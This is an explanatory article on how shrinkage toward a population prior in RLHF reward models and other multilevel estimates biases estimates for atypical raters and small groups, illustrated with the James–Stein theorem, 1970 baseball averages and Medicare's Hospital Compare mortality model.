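# Shrinkage toward a prior in reward models, and what it does to atypical preferences

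## What does a reward model estimate, and what is shrinkage?

A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers of large language models train a reward model on judgements from human raters, then use its scores to train the language model itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters disagree, and most of them supply only a few judgements, so any estimate of what one rater wants is based on little evidence. The usual statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimate part of the way toward a prior value, most often the average over all raters. Shrinkage lowers the overall error across raters, but when a rater's preferences are far from the average, it biases the estimate toward the average and away from what that rater wants.

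### From comparisons to scores

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and tune it on answers that people wrote. They then show raters two of the model's answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one of the survey's examples, taken from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models, the prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

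The reward model is often a language model too, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No rater judges the answers at this stage, so an error in the scores can directly affect the language model's behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how comparisons arise.

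That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians first used to rank competitors. If r(A) is the reward of answer A, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on differences, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

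The randomness in the formula can also come from more than one source, which matters for unusual raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula follows if each rater has a fixed opinion and these opinions differ by a personal bias of a suitable form. It also follows if all raters have the same opinion but their choices are partly random. A probability of 73% may therefore mean that 73 raters in 100 always prefer A and the other 27 really do want B, or that each rater would pick A 73 times out of 100.

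A reward model has little data on each answer, even when it estimates only a shared score. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of language models, Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Training still works because the reward model learns a function of an answer's features, so a comparison involving one answer also informs the scores of similar answers.

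To let raters differ, one gives the reward a subscript j for the rater:

P_j(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_j(A) − r_j(B))).

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this form with a separate reward function for each type of person. Each function is a weighted sum of the same features of the answer, so one type might give length a positive weight and another a negative one. A more limited version, which Liu and colleagues also review, uses a single reward for everybody and multiplies the reward difference by a number representing each rater's reliability. As long as that number is positive, raters can differ only in how consistently they follow the common ranking, so the model treats a rater who consistently prefers the opposite order as unreliable.

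When rewards differ between people, someone has to choose which one to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility and a robust aggregate, and regard the choice as the central statistical problem. Shrinkage matters most for personal utilities, because there is the least data for estimating each one. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate correction for each of 1,394 PRISM raters, who had scored answers from 0 to 100. Each rater had between 6 and 144 usable scores.

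### The two-level normal model

The statistics are easier to follow with ratings than with comparisons. Suppose the quantity of interest is how much a rater likes long answers, and write θ_j for the true preference of rater j. At the upper level, true preferences vary across raters in a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², the between-rater variance. At the lower level, each rating equals θ_j plus noise with variance σ². The average of n ratings by one rater, ȳ_j, then has a sampling variance of V = σ²/n. The estimate of θ_j is

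ω·ȳ_j + (1 − ω)·μ, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

The own-data weight ω is the share of the estimate that comes from the rater's own ratings, and μ is the shrinkage target. Raj applies the same formula to the raters of a reward model. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, write B for 1 − ω, so a large B means strong shrinkage toward μ.

Hoff's lecture slides *Estimation of group effects* weight each source of information in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The rater's own average has precision n/σ² and the population has precision 1/τ². Hoff illustrates this with radon measurements from Minnesota counties, on a logarithmic scale with an overall mean of 4.95. Lac qui Parle county has two measurements averaging 6.21, and its estimate falls to 5.24. Anoka county has 52 measurements averaging 4.48, and its estimate rises only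 to 4.53.

Even an unbiased average can need correcting because of regression toward the mean. Among many raters, the one with the highest average probably has a high true preference and some upward noise, so a second batch of that rater's ratings would probably average lower. Shrinkage lowers the estimate in advance to account for this expected drop. Charles Stein and Willard James formalized the idea in a theorem about the total error across three or more such estimates.

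Gelman and Hill (2007), in *Multilevel Linear Models*, describe the multilevel estimate as a compromise between complete pooling (ω = 0), which gives all raters the same estimate, and no pooling (ω = 1), which gives each rater a separate one. Values of ω between 0 and 1 correspond to partial pooling. According to the University of Toronto's *hierarchical models* course notes, the model reduces to complete pooling when the between-group variance is zero.

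Researchers who model annotators explicitly now usually use partial pooling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveyed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and found that most of the methods used partial pooling and none used complete pooling. Ordinary reward modelling, by contrast, usually fits one reward to everyone's comparisons.

In practice the analyst doesn't know μ, τ² and σ² beforehand and has to estimate them from the same raters. Raj takes the spread of the raters' separate estimates, subtracts the part that sampling noise alone would produce, and uses the remainder as τ². If the remainder is negative, τ² becomes zero and every rater gets the population value. The weight on a rater's own ratings therefore depends on the other raters. A person with the same ratings is pulled more strongly toward the population value when the population mostly agrees than when it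 is divided.

The model is also crude because it uses a single number per rater. A rater may like long answers about medicine and short ones about cooking, and the two-level model would treat that pattern as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates such interactions between annotator and item from item difficulty and from lasting differences between annotators. In its case study the interactions were substantial, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or diverged in their interpretations. Where the same is true of preferences, σ² partly reflects taste, and an estimate of ω that treats all of it as noise is too low.

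### Bias, variance and a worked example

An estimator's bias is the gap between its average result over many repetitions and the true value. Its variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance between the results and the true value, which equals the variance plus the squared bias.

A rater's deviation, d = θ_j − μ, is the difference between the rater's true preference and the shrinkage target. The rater's own average has no bias and a variance of V, so its mean squared error is V. The shrunk estimate has a bias of −(1 − ω)d and a variance of ω²V, so its mean squared error is ω²V + (1 − ω)²d². Shrinkage lowers the variance but adds a bias that grows with the rater's distance from everyone else.

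Suppose τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and a rater has d = 2. This rater is two standard deviations above the mean, and under the normal model about one person in 44 is at least that far above it.

| Ratings | V | ω | Expected estimate of the deviation | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
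| 20 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

With two ratings, the expected estimate is a mild preference for long answers, although the person's actual preference is strong. Four ratings recover half of the deviation, 20 recover five sixths, and 36 would recover nine tenths. The variance rises slightly between two and four ratings because the estimate gives more weight to ratings that are still noisy, and then it falls.

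Statisticians call the shrunk estimate the best linear unbiased predictor, a name that Hoff warns confuses people. The estimate is unbiased only on average over raters, because errors for people above the mean cancel errors for people below it. It is biased for any particular rater away from the mean, and collecting ratings from more people like that rater does not by itself remove the bias. Removing it requires more ratings per person or a change in μ or τ².

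### Why a penalty is also a prior

A training procedure can shrink its estimates without anyone mentioning a population of raters. Machine-learning practitioners routinely add a penalty that discourages large parameter values, a technique known as regularisation. Suppose an analyst picks the value of θ that minimises

Σ(y_i − θ)² + λ(θ − μ)²,

where the y_i are one rater's n ratings and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (nȳ + λμ) / (n + λ). This is a weighted average of ȳ and μ, with a weight of n/(n + λ) on the rater's own data. The two-level model has ω = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), and multiplying top and bottom by n/τ² turns this into n/(n + σ²/τ²). The two weights are identical when λ = σ²/τ². In the example above λ is 4, so the penalty has the same effect as four additional ratings that all fall exactly on the population mean.

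Bayes' rule leads to the same place. With a normal prior of mean μ and variance τ², the logarithm of the posterior probability density is, apart from a constant,

−Σ(y_i − θ)² / 2σ² − (θ − μ)² / 2τ².

Multiplying by −2σ² gives back the penalised sum of squares, so the value that minimises the penalised error is the most probable value under the prior.

The same argument applies to comparisons. The Bradley–Terry likelihood replaces the first term and the second term is unchanged, but ω no longer has a simple formula. Some methods state their priors explicitly. For example, *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the Bradley–Terry model a Bayesian form with a parameter for each rater's quality. A developer who tunes λ by trial and error also adopts a prior, perhaps unintentionally.

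Penalties of this kind usually pull a parameter toward zero, and what zero means depends on the parameter. If the parameter is the difference between a rater's reward and a shared reward, zero means the rater has the population's preference. If it is the weight on a feature such as length, zero means indifference to length.

### Unusual raters, small groups and mistakes

A rater with a large deviation is atypical, but not necessarily wrong or a member of a minority. Someone from a small language community may want the same answers as most people, and someone from the largest demographic group in the data may dislike the long, bulleted answers that everyone else rewards. A rating is mistaken when it fails to express what the rater wants. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical trouble with the interface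 as causes of such errors, and distinguishes them from legitimate variation between people.

There is fairly good evidence, though from particular tasks, that group membership poorly predicts individual deviation. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM raters (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English) explained their individual corrections. After adjustment for multiple tests, only the link between gender and a rater's baseline score remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. However, those corrections describe how people use a 0–100 scale more than which answers they like. Xu and Jurgens report mixed results across language tasks. For example, political and racial attitudes are associated with judgements of toxicity, but demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging word similarity.

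Most disagreement over answers does not look like error either. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where the raters saw only ties or slight differences. In a sample of the diverging pairs, answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. These shares are rough, since the researchers inferred the causes from reading the pairs and agreed only moderately with each other.

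Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. This inconsistency belongs in σ², where it lowers ω and strengthens the shrinkage for every rater, which is the right response to noise. A consistent mistake, such as always taking 1 for the best score and 5 for the worst, instead shifts that rater's apparent θ_j.

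Some methods settle such cases by majority. *NUTMEG* (2025) criticises existing models of annotator competence for treating consensus as correct, which risks discarding valid disagreement from minority subpopulations. The two-level model does not estimate competence, but it cannot distinguish the rater with the reversed scale from a rater with a real and unusual taste. If both have the same number of ratings and the same average, it gives them the same estimate.

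## Why does shrinkage lower total error, and who loses by it?

If true preferences follow a normal distribution, pulling estimates toward its mean lowers the average error. In the 1950s Charles Stein found that shrinkage can lower the expected total error for every possible set of true values, even sets that look nothing like a normal distribution. But the total can fall even while errors for a few raters grow much larger. Which raters these are depends on whether the shrunk estimates replace separate estimates for each rater or one estimate for everybody.

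### The James–Stein theorem

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered k independent measurements, X_1 to X_k. Each is normally distributed around its own unknown mean θ_i with a variance of 1. The usual estimate of θ_i is X_i itself, which has an expected squared error of 1, so the expected total is k. When k is at least three, some other estimator has a smaller expected total whatever the true means are. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula for one. For a target μ chosen in advance, the estimate of θ_i is

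μ + ω̂(X_i − μ), where ω̂ = 1 − (k − 2)/S and S = Σ(X_i − μ)².

Here ω̂ is an own-data weight that the analyst calculates from the measurements. If they scatter widely around the target, S is large and the estimator barely shrinks. If S is close to k, which is what noise alone would produce, it shrinks almost completely. (If S falls below k − 2 the weight turns negative, and analysts set it to zero.)

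The size of the gain depends on how well the target suits the true means. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper bound on the expected total error:

k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + D), where D = Σ(θ_i − μ)².

With 18 raters, separate estimates have an expected total error of 18. Shrinkage lowers this to 2 if every rater is exactly on the target, and to at most 10.5 if each is one standard error away. If each is five standard errors away, the bound is 17.5, so there is almost nothing to gain.

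Morris and Lysy work through an example with ten New York hospitals, each with an index of success in heart bypass surgery. The statewide average is about 0 and the noise variance is 1. S is 11.62, so ω̂ is 1 − 8/11.62, or 0.31. Shrinkage lowers the best hospital's index from 2.05 to 0.64 and the estimated total error from 10 to 4.5.

Noisy averages vary more than the true values behind them, with a variance of τ² + V instead of τ², and shrinkage removes the excess. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, use regression lines to explain why this helps. The unshrunken estimate follows the line that best predicts a measurement from the true value, but the analyst needs the line that best predicts the true value from a measurement. With only two points, both lines pass through both points and so coincide, which is consistent with the theorem requiring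 at least three.

The theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which a statistician estimates the abilities of 18 baseball players together with the share of foreign cars in Chicago, and shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common mean still lowers the expected total error. They add that the estimate for the cars depends on how the statistician codes them. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign and 60% domestic, the statistician can record either number, and both shrink toward roughly 27%. The first coding therefore lowers the estimated share of foreign cars, while the second raises it. Both codings lower the expected total error, but only one moves the estimate for the cars closer to the truth. A proof that shrinkage lowers total error is therefore not evidence that the target is sensible for any particular rater.

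### Why the guarantee covers only the sum

No estimator of a single mean beats X_i at every possible value of θ_i. Pulling the estimate toward μ reduces expected error when θ_i is near μ and increases it when θ_i is far enough away. According to Morris and Lysy, the James–Stein estimator trades off the components' errors against each other, so some may exceed V, but larger reductions in others make up for this.

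Efron and Morris report that the expected squared error for one component can reach about k/4 times that of its unshrunken estimate. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose k − 1 raters are exactly on the target and one has deviation d, in units where V = 1. Then S is about k + d², the estimator moves that rater's average toward the target by about k/(k + d²) of its distance, and the bias is about kd/(k + d²). The bias grows with d and then declines, because the outlier inflates S and weakens the shrinkage for everybody. It peaks at √k/2 when d = √k, which gives a squared bias of k/4.

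For the 1,394 PRISM raters whom Raj studied, k/4 is nearly 350. This bound is a worst case rather than a forecast, since reaching it would require one rater to be 37 standard errors away from a population that otherwise agreed perfectly. An outlier's influence on S limits the damage, but that influence fades in a large population, where one rater hardly changes the estimated weight. If ω is fixed, the squared bias (1 − ω)²d² grows without limit as d grows. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) makes the same point about Bayes rules in general, whose worst-case error is typically unbounded, and warns that good overall error can coexist with spectacular failures for some individuals or subpopulations.

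The guarantee also depends on how the errors are weighted. James and Stein weighted every component equally. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would accept this, since an error about a children's hospital or a remote one might matter more. If the weights are unequal enough, the James–Stein estimator no longer beats the separate estimates for every set of true values. For any given weights, some shrinkage estimator does, but which one depends on the weights, and only the unshrunken estimates are safe under all of them.

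Morris and Lysy apply a close relative of the James–Stein estimator to the hospital data and estimate each hospital's squared error separately. The estimates are 1.80 for the worst performer and 1.63 for the best, compared with 1 without shrinkage, while the other eight are all below 0.4. These estimates are noisy (several are negative, which no true expected error can be), but the pattern of higher error for the extreme hospitals and lower error for the rest matches the theory.

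Morris and Lysy prefer to judge an estimator by averaging over the population of true values as well as over the noise. By that standard, shrinkage lowers the expected error for every component. In the two-level model, the expected error for a rater drawn at random is V without shrinkage and ωV with it. I think this is the best argument for shrinkage, but it applies only when the analyst knows nothing about a rater except their ratings, so it doesn't cover someone the analyst already has reason to think unusual.

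### Which raters lose

A rater's mean squared error, as before, is ω²V + (1 − ω)²d² with shrinkage and V without it. Shrinkage is therefore worse for the rater when

(1 − ω)²d² > (1 − ω²)V, that is, when d² > V(1 + ω)/(1 − ω).

Substituting ω = τ²/(τ² + V) turns the right-hand side into 2τ² + V.

The other possible baseline is complete pooling, with an error of d². Partial pooling is worse than that when

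ω²V + (1 − ω)²d² > d², that is, when d² < ωV/(2 − ω).

The same substitution gives d² < τ²V/(τ² + 2V).

When τ² and V are both 1, ω is one half and the two break-even distances are 1.73 and 0.58. In a normal population about 8% of raters lie beyond 1.73 and about 44% lie within 0.58. The expected errors are:

| Deviation d | Separate estimates | Partial pooling | One pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
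| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 9.00 |

Partial pooling harms atypical raters compared with estimating each person separately, but helps them compared with using one estimate for everybody. A complaint that shrinkage suppresses unusual preferences is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative. Ordinary reward modelling fits a single reward, so a developer who switches from it to partial pooling moves the estimates of atypical raters toward what they want. The most typical raters lose by this switch, because their estimates pick up some noise from their own ratings. Nearly half of the population, between the two break-even distances, gains by either comparison, and nobody loses by both.

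Compared with separate estimates, shrinkage leaves 8% of raters worse off by 0.43 on average and the other 92% better off by 0.58. Separate estimates would come out ahead only if errors on the losing raters were weighted more than about 15 times as heavily as errors on the rest. Compared with complete pooling, shrinkage leaves 44% of raters worse off by 0.17 on average and the others better off by 1.02.

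Collecting more ratings per person increases the share of raters who lose by shrinkage. With τ² = 1 and a noise variance of 4, as in the earlier worked example, the first break-even distance falls from 2.00 at two ratings to 1.73 at four and 1.48 at twenty, and the share who lose rises from 5% to 8% to 14%. A rater two standard deviations above the mean breaks even with two ratings. With eight, shrinkage makes that person's expected error a third higher than a separate estimate would, though both errors are much smaller than with two ratings. Atypical raters with very few ratings can benefit from shrinkage because their own averages are so unreliable.

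All these percentages assume a normal population. Koenker and Gu simulated one in which half of the true values were −2 and half were +2, with a noise variance of 1. Everyone is two units from the mean, and the break-even distance is 3, so nobody does worse than with separate estimates. The average error fell from 1.00 to 0.80 under the best linear rule, and to 0.27 under a rule that used the true shape of the population. When one group is much smaller than the other, it fares worse, because its members share the same error.

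Shrinkage causes the most trouble in populations where most values are near the target and a few are far away. In an example from Efron's *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (2023), researchers compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy men. Because most genes showed little or no difference, the James–Stein weight applied to every gene was only 0.22, and a gene measured at 4 got an estimate of 0.90. When Efron used the data to fit a more flexible shape for the population, the estimate for that gene was 2.56.

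### The 1970 baseball season

The best-known test of the theorem uses baseball batting averages, the share of a player's official attempts (at bats) that end in a hit. Efron and Morris took 18 players who each had 45 at bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be exceptionally good, because they expected an extreme player to be less favourable to the method.

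The early averages had a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale where each has a noise variance of about 1. Shrinking them toward the mean of all 18, with a weight of 0.21 on each player's own average, cut the total to 5.01. The estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez.

Clemente's early average was .400, the shrunk estimate was .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The shrunk estimate was too low by .056 and the unshrunken one was too high by .054, so shrinkage hardly increased the error. With Efron and Morris's estimate of 0.26 for τ², the break-even formula gives a distance of 1.24 from the mean, and Clemente's later record puts him close to that, at about 1.2. Shrinkage increased the error more for Swoboda and Rodriguez because their early averages happened to be almost right.

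A player's results in one season reflect both ability and luck. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* separates the two by simulation. It treats each player's average for the rest of the season as his true ability and generates 1,000 sets of early records with 90 at bats each. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from .0384 to .0235, but it increased the error for the two players with the highest true averages and the two with the lowest. Clemente's root-mean-square error rose from .049 to .077, and all 1,000 of his shrunk estimates were below his true average. Doubling the at bats halves V, which lowers the break-even distance to about 1.0, and Clemente is farther out than that.

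A low total error can hide poor performance on genuinely unusual cases, which Efron (2010) calls the "Clemente problem" in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was a great hitter and didn't belong in a pool with 17 lesser ones, but the estimator had only the 45 at bats. An even better start would have helped him a little. When *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) gave him one by altering the data, the James–Stein estimator shrank every player's estimate less, not only his.

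How much the problem matters depends on what the estimates are for. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, imagines the same table as the cure rates of 18 experimental drugs for a terrible disease. Pulling the best drug down from .400 to .294 (his slightly different version of Clemente's estimate) then looks less attractive, because the whole purpose of the trial is to find such a drug. This illustrates Morris and Lysy's point about weights, since someone searching for exceptions cares most about the errors that shrinkage makes worse.

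### Limited translation

To limit the error for atypical raters, Efron and Morris proposed the limited translation estimator, which shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a fixed distance c from the rater's own average. Estimates near the target are the same as under ordinary shrinkage. Far from the target, the estimate is the rater's average moved c toward the target, so its error has a variance of V and a bias of c, and the expected squared error levels off at V + c² instead of growing with d².

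In the baseball problem they set the cap at 0.68 standard errors. The maximum component risk, meaning the largest expected error that any one player could face, fell from 4.60 to 1.52, and the estimator kept 80% of the savings over unshrunken averages. They also tried a looser cap, which keeps 90%. These are the players whose estimates changed:

| Player | First 45 at bats | James–Stein | Looser cap | Tighter cap | Rest of season |
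|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .313 | .329 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .292 | .308 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .249 | .249 | .242 | .285 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .208 | .194 | .200 |

The tighter cap made Clemente's estimate almost exact and greatly improved Alvis's, but it made the other five worse. Thurman Munson had started at .178 and went on to hit .316, the second-highest average of the group, so limiting the shrinkage left his estimate further from his later average. His error was the largest under every estimator, and on the transformed scale it grew from 1.08 with full shrinkage to 1.49 with the tighter cap. Compared with the raw averages, full shrinkage reduced total error by a factor of 3.50, the looser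 cap by 3.91 and the tighter cap by 3.01.

A cap takes effect when a record is extreme, but an extreme record may not reflect an extreme ability. Priors with heavier tails than the normal have the same problem. With one such prior, *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) raised Clemente's estimate from .290 to .314 but lowered Munson's from .245 to .238.

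Over many repetitions, the cap protects people who are truly unusual, including Munson. In the textbook chapter's simulation, a cap of one standard error cut Clemente's typical error from .077 to .056 and Munson's from .049 to .043. A .316 hitter like Munson usually starts well, and his slow start in 1970 was bad luck. The squares of the chapter's figures add up to a total error of about .0195 with the cap and .0235 without it. This probably overstates the cap's benefit, because the averages that the simulation treats as true abilities are themselves partly luck. Alvis's .200, for instance, came from only 70 at bats.

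When the population really is normal, the cap raises the average error. Koenker and Gu measured the increase with τ² and V both equal to 1, where full shrinkage has an average error of 0.50 and no limit on the worst case. Capping the movement at about one standard error raised the average to 0.53, and capping it at about 0.6 standard errors raised it to 0.60. By their formula, the worst case is about 2.0 with the first cap and about 1.4 with the second. The extra average error comes from raters like Munson in 1970, whose few ratings happened to be further from the mean than their real preferences.

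## When does the loss fall systematically on small groups?

In the baseball example, shrinkage lowered some players' estimates and raised others', and the changes added up to zero over all 18 players. The changes don't cancel within a group if each member has little data, and therefore a low own-data weight, and the members all deviate from the shrinkage target in the same direction. Every member's estimate is then likely to be wrong in the same direction, and so is the group's average.

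### How individual errors add up

Suppose a group has m members, and the true preference of member j is

θ_j = μ + δ + u_j.

Here μ is the population mean, which serves as the shrinkage target, δ is the deviation that all members share, and u_j is the member's own difference from the rest of the group, which averages zero. Everyone gives the same number of ratings and so has the same own-data weight ω. The shrunk estimate for member j is μ + ω(ȳ_j − μ), and the average of these estimates over the group is

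μ + ω(ȳ_G − μ),

where ȳ_G is the mean of all the group's ratings. The expected value of ȳ_G is μ + δ, so the expected average estimate is μ + ωδ. It misses the group's true mean by (1 − ω)δ, and m does not appear in that expression. More members make ȳ_G more precise, but the estimator still applies ω to each person separately.

For example, a group might have 100 raters with 4 ratings each, a noise variance of 4, a within-group variance of 1 and a shared deviation of 2 from the population mean. This example assumes for now that the group is too small a part of the population to affect μ or τ². Then V is 1, ω is one half, and the average estimate is 1.0 above the population mean instead of 2.0. This bias of 1.0 remains although the group's own mean has a standard error of √((1 + 1)/100), or about 0.14. With 10,000 such raters, the standard error would fall to 0.014, but the bias would still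 be 1.0.

The raters' shared direction away from the mean matters as much as their lack of data. If 50 of the raters were two units above the mean and 50 were two units below it, each person's estimate would still have a bias of 1.0, but the group's average would be right.

Small groups fare worse than large ones because a large group pulls the population mean toward itself and increases the between-rater variance, which weakens the shrinkage. The table assumes a group whose true mean is 2 units above everyone else's, four ratings per person, and the same variances as before.

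| Group's share of all raters | ω | Group's average estimate too low by | Everyone else's too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In every row, the two errors cancel when weighted by each group's share of the population, so an analyst who checked only the average bias across all raters would find none.

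### Exchangeability

The two-level model uses one μ and one τ² for every rater. This assumes the raters are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the ratings, the analyst has no information about whose preferences differ or how. Formally, the joint prior distribution of θ_1 to θ_k stays the same if the analyst shuffles the raters' labels.

Whether exchangeability is a reasonable assumption depends on what the analyst knows. It can be reasonable even when some members of the population differ from the rest in a similar way, if nobody recorded who they are, but the estimates for that group will still be biased. Once the analyst can identify the members and has reason to expect them to differ, a common target is hard to justify. Clemente's earlier seasons provided this kind of information about a single player.

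The number of ratings a person gives can also be related to their preferences. If it is unrelated, strong shrinkage for people with few ratings does no systematic harm. But if people with few ratings also tend to want something different, the estimator relies most on the common target for the people whom that target suits least. The best-documented example comes from American hospitals.

### Medicare's Hospital Compare

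Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, publishes hospital death rates to help patients choose a hospital. In 2007, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), introduced a new mortality model on its Hospital Compare website (Silber 2019, *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*). The model covered several conditions, including heart attack. About 15% of patients admitted with a heart attack die within 30 days.

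Small hospitals were the hard part. If a hospital treats one heart-attack patient in a year and that patient dies, its observed death rate is 100%. Mark Chassin and colleagues had earlier ranked hospitals by the statistical significance of their excess deaths, but a hospital with very few patients can hardly ever reach significance, so small hospitals always looked average. CMS adopted a random-effects model instead, in which the log-odds of death for patient i at hospital h are

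α_h + x_i·β.

The x_i are the patient's risk factors, such as age and earlier heart attacks, and β contains their effects, which are the same at every hospital. Every hospital's effect α_h comes from the same normal distribution. This is the two-level model again, with hospitals in place of raters and patients in place of ratings. To get the published figure, CMS divides the hospital's predicted death rate by the rate expected if a typical hospital had treated the same patients, and multiplies the result by the national rate.

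Silber estimated the weight on each hospital's own data by treating its predicted rate as a mixture of its observed rate and its expected rate, which is what a typical hospital would have achieved. For the fifth of hospitals with the fewest patients, the weight on the observed rate was about 0.05. Even very large hospitals generally had weights below 0.5.

This is a problem because small hospitals tend to have higher death rates. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) analysed 734,972 heart-attack hospitalisations in 4,128 hospitals and found lower 30-day mortality at hospitals with higher volume. There is similar evidence for other conditions. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 17 studies and found 10% lower odds of dying in hospital at high-volume hospitals, though results varied widely between studies. The cause could be experience,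 equipment or staffing, but the correlation alone makes the national average a poor target for small hospitals.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested Hospital Compare's random-effects model on 208,157 heart-attack patients in 3,629 hospitals. They compared its adjusted death rates with those from ordinary logistic regression. The random-effects model significantly underestimated deaths at low-volume hospitals, and adding hospital volume significantly improved its predictions. Silber later wrote that the smallest fifth of hospitals, as a group, had a risk of death 50% higher than the largest fifth, while the published figures made thousands of small hospitals look average.

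Small hospitals may have had more deaths because their patients were sicker. Under the Hospital Compare model, this accounted for nearly all the extra deaths. George, Ročková and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, using the records of 377,615 heart-attack patients in 4,289 hospitals. They fitted several models to two years of data and kept the following six months for testing. They then took all 1,302 test-period patients at the 747 lowest-volume hospitals, which had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years.

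These patients really were sicker. They averaged 84 years of age, against 78 at the highest-volume hospitals, and 22% had dementia, against 12%. The researchers therefore matched each of them with five patients at high-volume hospitals who had similar ages, illnesses and estimated risks. They then compared the actual death rates with what each model predicted for the same people:

| | Smallest hospitals | Matched patients at largest hospitals | Difference (points) |
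|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 |
| Hospital Compare model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Model with a volume-dependent target | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 |
| Model with further hospital characteristics | 29.6% | 21.0% | 8.6 |

Of the 1,302 patients at the smallest hospitals, about 369 died, while the Hospital Compare model predicted about 301 deaths. The observed death rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, a gap too large to be due to chance given a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. The model also made large hospitals look worse than they were. A patient comparing the two kinds of hospital would have seen less than a fifth of the real difference in death rates.

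### Checking predictions against the group

Nobody could have discovered the error from one small hospital, because the 747 hospitals averaged fewer than two test patients each, and the outcomes of two patients are consistent with any plausible death rate. But there was plenty of data on small hospitals as a group.

George and colleagues turn this into a general check on whether a model's individual predictions add up to what is known about the group. They begin with advice people would follow without a model, such as avoiding hospitals that rarely treat heart attacks. They test the advice on new data without using the model, as in the matched comparison above. Then they add up the model's predictions for the same patients and check whether the totals match. The Hospital Compare model failed this check, while its replacements came close to matching.

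The check shows only whether a model's predictions fit the data, which is what matters for judging a shrinkage target. It doesn't show that small hospitals cause the extra deaths. Some unmeasured difference between the patients might explain part of the gap, and it would affect the matched comparison and the models in much the same way.

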